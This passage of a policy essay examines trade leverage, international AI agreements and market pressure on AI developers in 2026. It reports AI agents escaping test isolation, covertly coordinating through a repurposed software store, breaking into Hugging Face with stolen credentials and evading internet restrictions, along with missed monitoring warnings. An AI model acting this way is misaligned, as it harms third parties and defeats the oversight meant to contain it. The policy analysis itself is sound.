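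Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended its October rules for a year and promised to buy American soybeans, but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

The United States yielded to economic pressure on an export control, which American officials had long described as a national security matter not open to bargaining. Its decision in July to allow sales of the H20 chip again, which the commerce secretary had linked to rare-earth magnets, also suggests that it yielded to such pressure.

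But the dispute was about trade and access to technology, and China did not ask the United States to slow its own AI development. The ownership rule was a month old, and the main controls on advanced chips stayed in place. A government may give up a minor rule to avoid a magnet shortage but refuse to give up an AI programme it values far more. The episode shows that China can impose a serious loss and that American leaders believe it will, but not that the loss is large enough to change what American laboratories build.

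China has kept this leverage under the truce. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that rare-earth shipments in November were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

China's leverage did not prevent the American rule on remote access to chips in November 2026. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but the rule took effect two days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Fear of China's response may have influenced earlier decisions. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. Asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he did not think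 "you want to insult China just before you get there". By then the Nvidia scandal had also created domestic pressure for a tougher rule.

The United States is trying to become less dependent on Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. New mines and magnet factories take years to build, so China's leverage should last for some time. But each time China uses that leverage, it gives Washington another reason to pay for substitutes.

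### Certifying countries and controlling chips

Researchers have drafted several plans for using trade to enforce limits on AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify jurisdictions whose governments hold their AI companies to agreed safety standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. International bodies already oversee civil aviation and shipping through national governments in a similar way.

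Importers and their customers would pay much of the cost. If the United States lost its certification, a French carmaker might have to stop using American AI in its designs or lose the right to sell its cars in other participating countries. The ban would be a serious threat because it is so broad, but customs officers could not tell from a car whether an engineer had used a forbidden model. Even a careful firm would fall under the ban, which would give it a reason to press its government for better rules. The proposal does not cover military AI, so a government could move a risky project into its armed forces.

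Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition of countries that would rely on the American and allied hold over the chip supply. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and act together to keep outsiders from undermining these commitments. They could deny chips to a country that refused to join and built dangerous systems.

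Chip makers would lose sales, and richer members would pay for the benefits they shared. Members would have to know where chips went and what buyers did with them, which smuggling and remote access make difficult. The plan could put pressure on China, but the United States would have to accept regulation voluntarily. China has already lived with four years of chip controls and would need to believe that joining would end them.

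### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a much more detailed plan in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would probably gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it on everyone else.

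The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility.

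The limit on chips makes a secret violation harder. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 hidden chips could do it in about a month. Inspectors would therefore look mainly for large unregistered groups of chips. They could draw on supply-chain records, electricity use, national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, whom members would protect and offer asylum. A member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order from the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body.

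Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. Because military strikes might follow the sanctions, it would be hard to tell whether a country that gave way after sanctions began feared the strikes or the loss of trade.

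The draft is much better suited to stopping third countries than to stopping its two leaders, the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres, and probably a finding that it had broken the rules. Both also have a veto in the Security Council. Article XII would still allow another member state to act on its own evidence, but that state would be confronting a superpower without official support.

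Small countries may hesitate to join MIRI's proposed coalition because monitoring outsiders is expensive for them, so MIRI expects richer members to help, with the United States and China doing much of the early work. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. Outsiders would lose access to the coalition's chips and chip-making machines, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. The import bans would also protect companies inside the coalition from rivals that saved money by skipping safety work.

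A country that gave in to these penalties would need to know that they would end. Protective Actions must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, and members must publicly state the conditions for ending them. Article XII contains no similar duty to lift sanctions, though a government might want a written commitment after the United States withdrew from the Iran agreement.

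MIRI favours preventing unsafe AI development (denial) over deterring it with penalties. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors will want to win so badly that no penalty can deter them, and that a coalition must "make it impossible" for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. MIRI points to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions. MIRI would therefore require any country leaving its proposed AI agreement to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches allowing each to shut down the other's clusters permanently.

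### A coalition of middle powers

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed a plan that could start without either superpower. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement that took effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, no member would have to confront a superpower.

The population threshold is harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a fifth of world output but have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. To meet the threshold, they would need India or several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. A coalition could also pass both thresholds without Taiwan or South Korea, but it would then have little power over the supply of chips despite its large market.

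Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would rise in agreed steps, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence. Each step would correspond to a published limit on research, so the United States and China would know in advance what would trigger it. This makes the plan a clearer case of deterrence by penalty than MIRI's draft.

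As more countries joined, staying outside would become more expensive. The hope behind the plan is that one superpower would eventually join, which would put great pressure on the other to do the same. If both joined, they would face the same limits and be less afraid that the other would win.

This plan is weak on detection. It relies on a verification system like MIRI's, which depends on countries admitting inspectors, and a superpower that refused to join would not admit them. The coalition would have to rely on whistleblowers, satellite images and its own spies, but many likely members get much of their intelligence from the United States, one of the countries they would need to watch.

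| Plan | What triggers a penalty | Who pays for it | How members detect a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A government fails to enforce agreed standards | Importers, consumers and chip exporters in participating countries | Checks on the government's own oversight |
| *Chips for Peace* | An outsider undermines the members' safety rules | Chip makers; richer members that share AI's benefits | Tracking of chips and their use |
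| MIRI draft | Banned training or research, or staying outside the agreement | Chip makers; richer members that fund monitoring | Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| Middle-power plan | Research that crosses an agreed limit | All members, through lost trade and shared retaliation | Inspections of members; intelligence on outsiders |

### Retaliation and military dependence

A target could break up such a coalition by punishing its members one at a time. Suppose ten countries join, and each loses 5 in trade but would gain 30 if the pressure succeeded. The target then retaliates with penalties that cost the coalition 40 in total. If the members share the penalties equally, each loses 9, which is less than the 30 it could gain. If one country bears all the penalties and nobody compensates it, that country loses 45 and would do better to leave.

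Even with equal sharing, countries would be tempted to leave, because one that left would save its 9 and still gain 30 if the other nine held together. The policy analyst Anton Leicht makes this objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, citing "great rewards for defection". He praises the plan's honesty about what it would take to coerce a superpower, but thinks governments with such different politics would never agree to it.

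American pressure can work quickly on a single country. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, many of them American. Two days later Canada cancelled the tax, just before the first payments were due. A limit on frontier AI would affect some of the same companies and matter far more to Washington.

Under the plan, members would impose penalties together, share the cost of any retaliation, and restrict trade with any member that left. This is the right remedy in principle, but it depends on governments covering one another's losses during a crisis. Since the end of 2023, the European Union has had a law that allows a joint response when another country uses economic pressure against it or one of its members. The EU did not use the law in the first two years, even though the United States raised tariffs on European goods during that time.

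Military dependence on the United States makes joint action even harder. Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese invasion, South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. This kind of dependence made governments yield to Washington over nuclear weapons, and it would weaken these countries' position if they tried to restrain American AI.

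States that used their economic leverage against the United States or China would also damage their own industries. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from North American customers in 2024. Leicht calls using such leverage "economically suicidal", although he thinks some governments might try it if AI did enough damage to their economies or their standing. He would prefer middle powers to strengthen their own economies and their defences against AI misuse, which might eventually give them more influence over how AI is developed.

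In past studies, sanctions succeeded more often between friendly countries and against democracies, which gives middle powers one advantage. The United States might give in to its allies over a loss that China would endure. But the countries imposing sanctions in those studies were usually much larger than their targets, so the findings may not apply to pressure on the United States.

### When superintelligence seems close

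By the middle-power plan's own account, even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. If isolation cost the United States 10 per cent of GDP a year for five years, the total would be half a year's GDP. A president who saw an even chance of a benefit worth two years' GDP would put the expected benefit at one year's GDP, twice the cost, and would accept isolation.

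A coalition therefore has its best chance early, before either superpower expects to win soon. But other governments are also least worried then and have the least reason to accept the costs. The plan calls for countries to sign quickly for this reason, and MIRI also warns that delay will make an agreement harder to enforce.

A threat of isolation could even speed up development. Copeland found that states become more dangerous when they expect to lose trade they depend on. A government that expected to lose its chip supply next year might put every chip it had into one large training run now. Because the steps in the middle-power plan are published, each superpower can see what it can do without a penalty. This reduces the danger only if the superpower can accept those limits.

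The concession assumes that leaders see superintelligence mainly as a prize, but they might become more afraid of losing control as it came closer. The model by Roussel and colleagues implies that a frightened government would need less outside pressure to pause. MIRI's plan depends heavily on this growing fear. MIRI compares its coalition to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, which overcame deep hostility because both sides feared Germany more than each other.

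### The US–China talks after September 2026

The American and Chinese governments now discuss AI and trade in the same talks, but they have not announced any economic penalty for unsafe AI. After their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They planned the next exchange for November.

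InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the American announcement did not say which incidents would require a warning or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

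The dialogue could still lead to shared safety practices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he also said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

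Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to exclude every plan described here.

These talks resemble the early stages of the path in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement. The two countries would begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and tell each other about major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits that inspectors could check. An economic penalty would need to be tied to breaking a limit of this kind.

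If the two governments agreed on a limit, they could tie trade benefits to it. The September summit produced a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Even if those tariffs fell by 20 percentage points, each side would save only about $6 billion a year, far too little to stop a government that thinks it is close to superintelligence. The supply of chips and rare earths would be a much stronger incentive, but each government currently restricts its exports for other reasons.

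## Do customers, investors and insurers make AI firms more careful?

Foreign governments have little hope of forcing the United States or China to stop, but private parties can put pressure on AI developers without a treaty. Customers can leave, investors can sell their shares, insurers can refuse cover and victims can sue. Any of these could make a risky launch cost a firm more than a careful one. The events of 2026 are a useful test of whether this pressure works, because models from several leading developers broke into other organisations' computers that year, while Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share sales in history.

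### Customers

Businesses have good reason to drop an AI supplier whose model leaks their data or deletes their files, but much less reason to drop one whose model harms somebody else. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the episode did not affect customer data or how OpenAI's products worked, so a bank that used ChatGPT, for example, would have lost nothing.

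Customers who do object have few other suppliers to choose from. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that large companies accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they would otherwise have to do without frontier AI. It was also unclear after the summer of 2026 which developer was safest. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins, and the British government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

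The largest known boycott of an AI developer was about politics. When OpenAI agreed early in 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified network, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their subscriptions. Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reports the campaign's claim of 2.5 million pledges, and Anthropic's Claude became the top AI app in Apple's American store. Even if everyone who pledged had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost only about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. But the boycott shows that consumers can switch quickly when a rival offers a similar product.

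Customers may also turn away from more cautious developers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, safeguards on the leading American models blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* adds that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run some of their services on Chinese models because these cost 60 to 90 per cent less. A developer that spends more on safety and charges for it could lose customers like these.

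Nvidia's alliance is the closest thing to a business response to the breach, but it looks more like a commercial opportunity than a punishment of OpenAI. It brought together 37 companies to share security tools and left out Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Nvidia also used it to promote open models, which suit a company that sells chips to everyone.

### Share prices

If a developer is publicly traded, an event study can estimate how much an accident cost its shareholders. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual method. Analysts use the share's normal relationship with its industry and the wider market to predict its return on the day of the accident. They then subtract the predicted return from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a share should have risen by 1 per cent but fell by 4 per cent,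 its abnormal return is minus 5 per cent. This method will underestimate the loss if the accident also lowered the share prices of the other AI companies in the comparison.

There is very little evidence of this kind about AI. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) looked at five American companies that had AI incidents and found an average abnormal return of minus 21.04 per cent. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days. One disaster can dominate an average of only five companies, and these companies used AI rather than developing it. Research on cyberattacks draws on hundreds of cases and typically finds a loss of around 1 per cent, which is a more believable guide to an ordinary incident.

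Nobody can study the effect of OpenAI's July breach on its share price, because OpenAI had no listed shares. Meta, SpaceX (which owns SpaceXAI) and Google's parent company are listed, but their share prices also reflect their advertising or rocket businesses.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its stock-market filing in June 2026, published the filing in October and began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has not published such a filing, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company is considering a listing in 2027.

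Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's filing has 38 pages of risks. A long list of risks is weak evidence of caution, because companies that sell shares must disclose what could go wrong, and a warning in the filing helps to protect them if an investor later sues. The prospect of such a lawsuit gives a listed firm more reason to be honest about accidents than to prevent them.

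Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If so, the firm that causes an accident would bear only part of the commercial losses, and the rest would fall on its rivals. Being careful also wouldn't fully protect a firm from its rivals' accidents, which gives it a reason to want rules for everyone.

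The other warning is that Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing bills are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year if spread evenly, and cannot cancel most of them. A firm that delays a model for safety still has to pay these bills, so exposure to suppliers and lenders can push it to go faster.

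Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale, so it could afford some delay. Woodward and Rogoyski's description of the frontier laboratories as commercially fragile therefore fits it less well than it once did. Its founders also hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders who want more caution or more speed can do little except sell.

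Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83, and the shares closed 17.1 per cent higher on the first day. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers had cut their estimates of the company's value in the preceding weeks, from as much as $2 trillion to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion. But they did so after a briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology shares. Intropic, which analyses stock indexes, expects index funds to buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Those funds buy a company because it is in the index, regardless of its safety record.

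Investors consider AI accidents, mostly as a business expense. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls rogue AI "a real investment risk" and expects it to lead to legal liability and tighter regulation. Share prices reflect the risk of human extinction much less well, because an investor who foresaw it could not profit from being right. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone.

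### Insurers

Insurers can make firms safer by charging careful ones less and refusing to cover those that skip basic precautions. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes many of the model safety codes that states and cities adopt. To play a similar role in AI, insurers would need to see how developers test and contain their models and be able to estimate the likely losses.

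Most insurers are instead withdrawing from covering AI-related damage. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies, according to CSIS, and more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Some may never use them. AIG, for example, has permission but says it has no current plans to do so. Insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, and they fear that a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

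An insurance exclusion that applies however a firm behaves gives the firm no reason to be careful, just as a sanction doesn't restrain a country that expects it either way. A few specialist insurers do cover companies that meet conditions on how they manage AI, but their limits are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

AI developers have little insurance to lose. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor notes that sources dispute the figure. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered insuring themselves through subsidiaries, which would leave no outside insurer to inspect their work. AI laboratories also face no insurance requirement comparable to the one for oil tankers. In 2012, nearly all major oil ports required ships to have liability insurance, so Iran's exports plummeted when the United States and its European allies cut off that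 insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil.

Even a large insurance market might not make AI firms much more careful. CSIS cites a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers may even have helped to finance the criminals.

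### Lawsuits

The cumulative number of lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Many are about copyright or harm to individual users rather than loss of control. The largest settlement so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors, partly from its own funds. That is less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.24 billion according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

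Lawsuits can change a product when the harm is specific and public. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. Within about a month, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Publicity and regulators' interest probably mattered as well as the money at stake, but the timing suggests the case at least sped up the change.

Business customers have a weaker position in court because they have signed contracts. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million through a faulty model could recover at most $1 million. OpenAI does protect customers against copyright claims, but the limit still applies to harms such as cyberattacks by an AI system.

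Hugging Face had no such contract with OpenAI, so this limit would not protect OpenAI from any claim by Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. He asked for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The full $100 million would be about 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's annual revenue at its reported autumn rate.

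### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Customers can take away a firm's income, investors can drive its value to zero and courts can bankrupt it, but nobody can make it pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It matters little when a firm can afford the damage it causes, but the worst AI accidents could cost more than any company is worth.

A hypothetical firm worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to launch a model before finishing its safety tests. Launching early would earn it an extra $15 billion but carry a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which the tests would prevent. Society's expected loss from an early launch is therefore $100 billion. The firm can lose at most its $1 trillion value, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. On average, launching early leaves the firm at least $5 billion better off, while society loses far more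 than the firm gains.

The result would be the same if the harm were $100 trillion, because the firm would still lose only $1 trillion. A smaller firm has even less reason to wait, since its expected loss would be $200 million if it were worth $20 billion. These figures also assume a court would certainly hold the firm responsible. If the chance of that were one in two, and customers and investors did nothing, the trillion-dollar firm's expected loss would fall to $5 billion.

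Compulsory insurance is one standard remedy. Suppose the law required the hypothetical firm to insure itself for another $1 trillion of damage, at a premium equal to the expected cost. Launching early would add $10 billion to the premium. With the firm's own expected loss, the total would be $20 billion, more than the early launch is worth, so the firm would finish its tests. This works only if the insurer knows whether the tests are finished. Otherwise, it would charge the same premium either way.

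The amount of cover available is a bigger obstacle. A trillion dollars is more than 3,000 times the cover OpenAI reportedly has. Anthropic says in its filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has proposed compulsory insurance modelled on the rules for nuclear power. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund. This increases the money available for compensation, but the Act also limits operators' total liability.

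CSIS objects that about a hundred reactors are at known sites under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This is a good objection to insuring every use of AI in the same way, but it is less convincing for accidents during training and testing, since only a few firms build frontier models and the July breach began inside one of them. CSIS suggests that the government should cover the largest losses, which might persuade insurers to return. But unless the government charged risky developers more, taxpayers would take on the part of the loss that developers already ignore.

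The other usual remedy is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and discourage bad conduct. They achieve nothing after a catastrophe that has bankrupted the firm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts instead award them after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

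Suppose the invented firm's early launch also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a near miss that does $100 million of damage. The penalty for a near miss would have to be about $50 billion, or 500 times the damage, to make the firm wait. The United States Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. At nine times, the firm would pay $1 billion in total after a near miss, which would add only $100 million to the expected cost of launching early.

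| Rule in the invented example | Firm's expected cost of launching early | Does a gain of $15 billion outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $10 billion | Yes |
| Compulsory cover for another $1 trillion | $20 billion | No |
| Near misses punished at nine times the damage | $10.1 billion | Yes |
| Near misses punished at 500 times the damage | About $15 billion | Barely, if at all |

### The breach of Hugging Face

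OpenAI had a great deal to lose when its agents attacked Hugging Face, since investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. If the fear of losing customers and investors makes developers careful, it should have made OpenAI careful before the attack.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they found flaws in a software store they were allowed to use, turned it into a message board and reached the internet through it. Most of the tasks they discussed there had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere, and between 10 and 13 July they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly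 believed that the test also required proof of how they had found it.

OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents caused the software store to fail, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing before it understood what they had done. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

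Economic exposure had little visible effect in this sequence. The people who handled the July failure did not know about the earlier warning, and a firm cannot weigh the cost of an accident that its managers do not foresee. The prospect of a penalty might have justified better monitoring in general, but it had not led to enough monitoring by July.

### The pauses and the shelved model

The firms became more cautious after the accidents. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow work on its next flagship model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and learn from their scores. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, according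 to its *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. But in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

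Another incident followed at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

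| Step in 2026 | Reason given or reported | What else was pressing on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra (August) | Its own safety framework required stronger safeguards | The recent breach; contact with the White House |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Monitoring and containment had to stay ahead of the risk | Hugging Face's demands; damage to OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests (August) | To improve alignment and security | Its own break-ins; the coming share sale |
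| OpenAI pauses again (September) | An agent had evaded its restrictions | Official investigations; reports that agents had probed government websites |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Fundraising; competition from Anthropic |

These steps count as restraint because both firms had the chips and staff to continue. Both gave safety as the reason. OpenAI said in August that it wanted to take the time its standards required, and did not mention customers or investors. But such a statement does not rule out that the firm also feared a penalty.

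OpenAI also had a practical reason to stop, even without an outside threat, because its agents had taken down one of its own services and gained control of a research cluster. The motive for shelving the model is similarly unclear, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell to a customer such as a bank.

The pauses seem to have been affordable, although their full cost is unknown. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its new safeguards came at "great cost". Experts told the magazine that the computing power used to investigate the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes engineers' time and the delay to future models, which could cost far more. OpenAI kept working on customers' products during the August pause and began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a month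 after announcing that it would slow down.

Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI more. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the time of the stock-market filing Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best model available. OpenAI gave up a chance to respond quickly while it was also trying to raise money. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a leading firm will accept a commercial loss to be safer, but it does not show that OpenAI did so because it feared a larger one.

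### Revenue and valuation after the accidents

Neither company visibly suffered in the market. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August. In October, sources told Reuters that it had reached $50 billion, with growth accelerating after the release of Astra, according to The Paypers. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, nearly 50% above its March valuation.

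Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent in the third quarter, when it disclosed its break-ins. That was slower than its earlier growth, but Mowshowitz attributes the company's difficulties mainly to disappointing models, a data-retention problem and competition from OpenAI. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

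Both companies might have grown even faster without the accidents, but there is no way to know. Customers and investors may also have stayed because the firms paused and explained what had gone wrong. A developer that hid a breach or did nothing about it could fare much worse. Even so, a rival deciding how much to spend on preventing a similar accident would see little cause for worry in these figures.

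### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Competition can make a firm less careful even when it fears an accident. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

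Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the least careful firms would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company kept commitments to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk.

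Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that the change was a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with AI's progress. He also worried that giving up fixed thresholds could let danger increase gradually without ever reaching a point at which anyone had promised to stop.

The company's argument is reasonable if its rivals would continue and gain from its absence. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, where each side will pause only if it expects the other to. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and it has a strong financial interest in the answer. A promise to pause only when far ahead will also rarely apply in a close race, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

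Anthropic has since told investors something similar. Mowshowitz takes its prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but will slow development only if the whole industry does, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't build AI that can improve itself. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Companies use a prospectus to reassure investors, so Anthropic may be willing to give up more than it told them.

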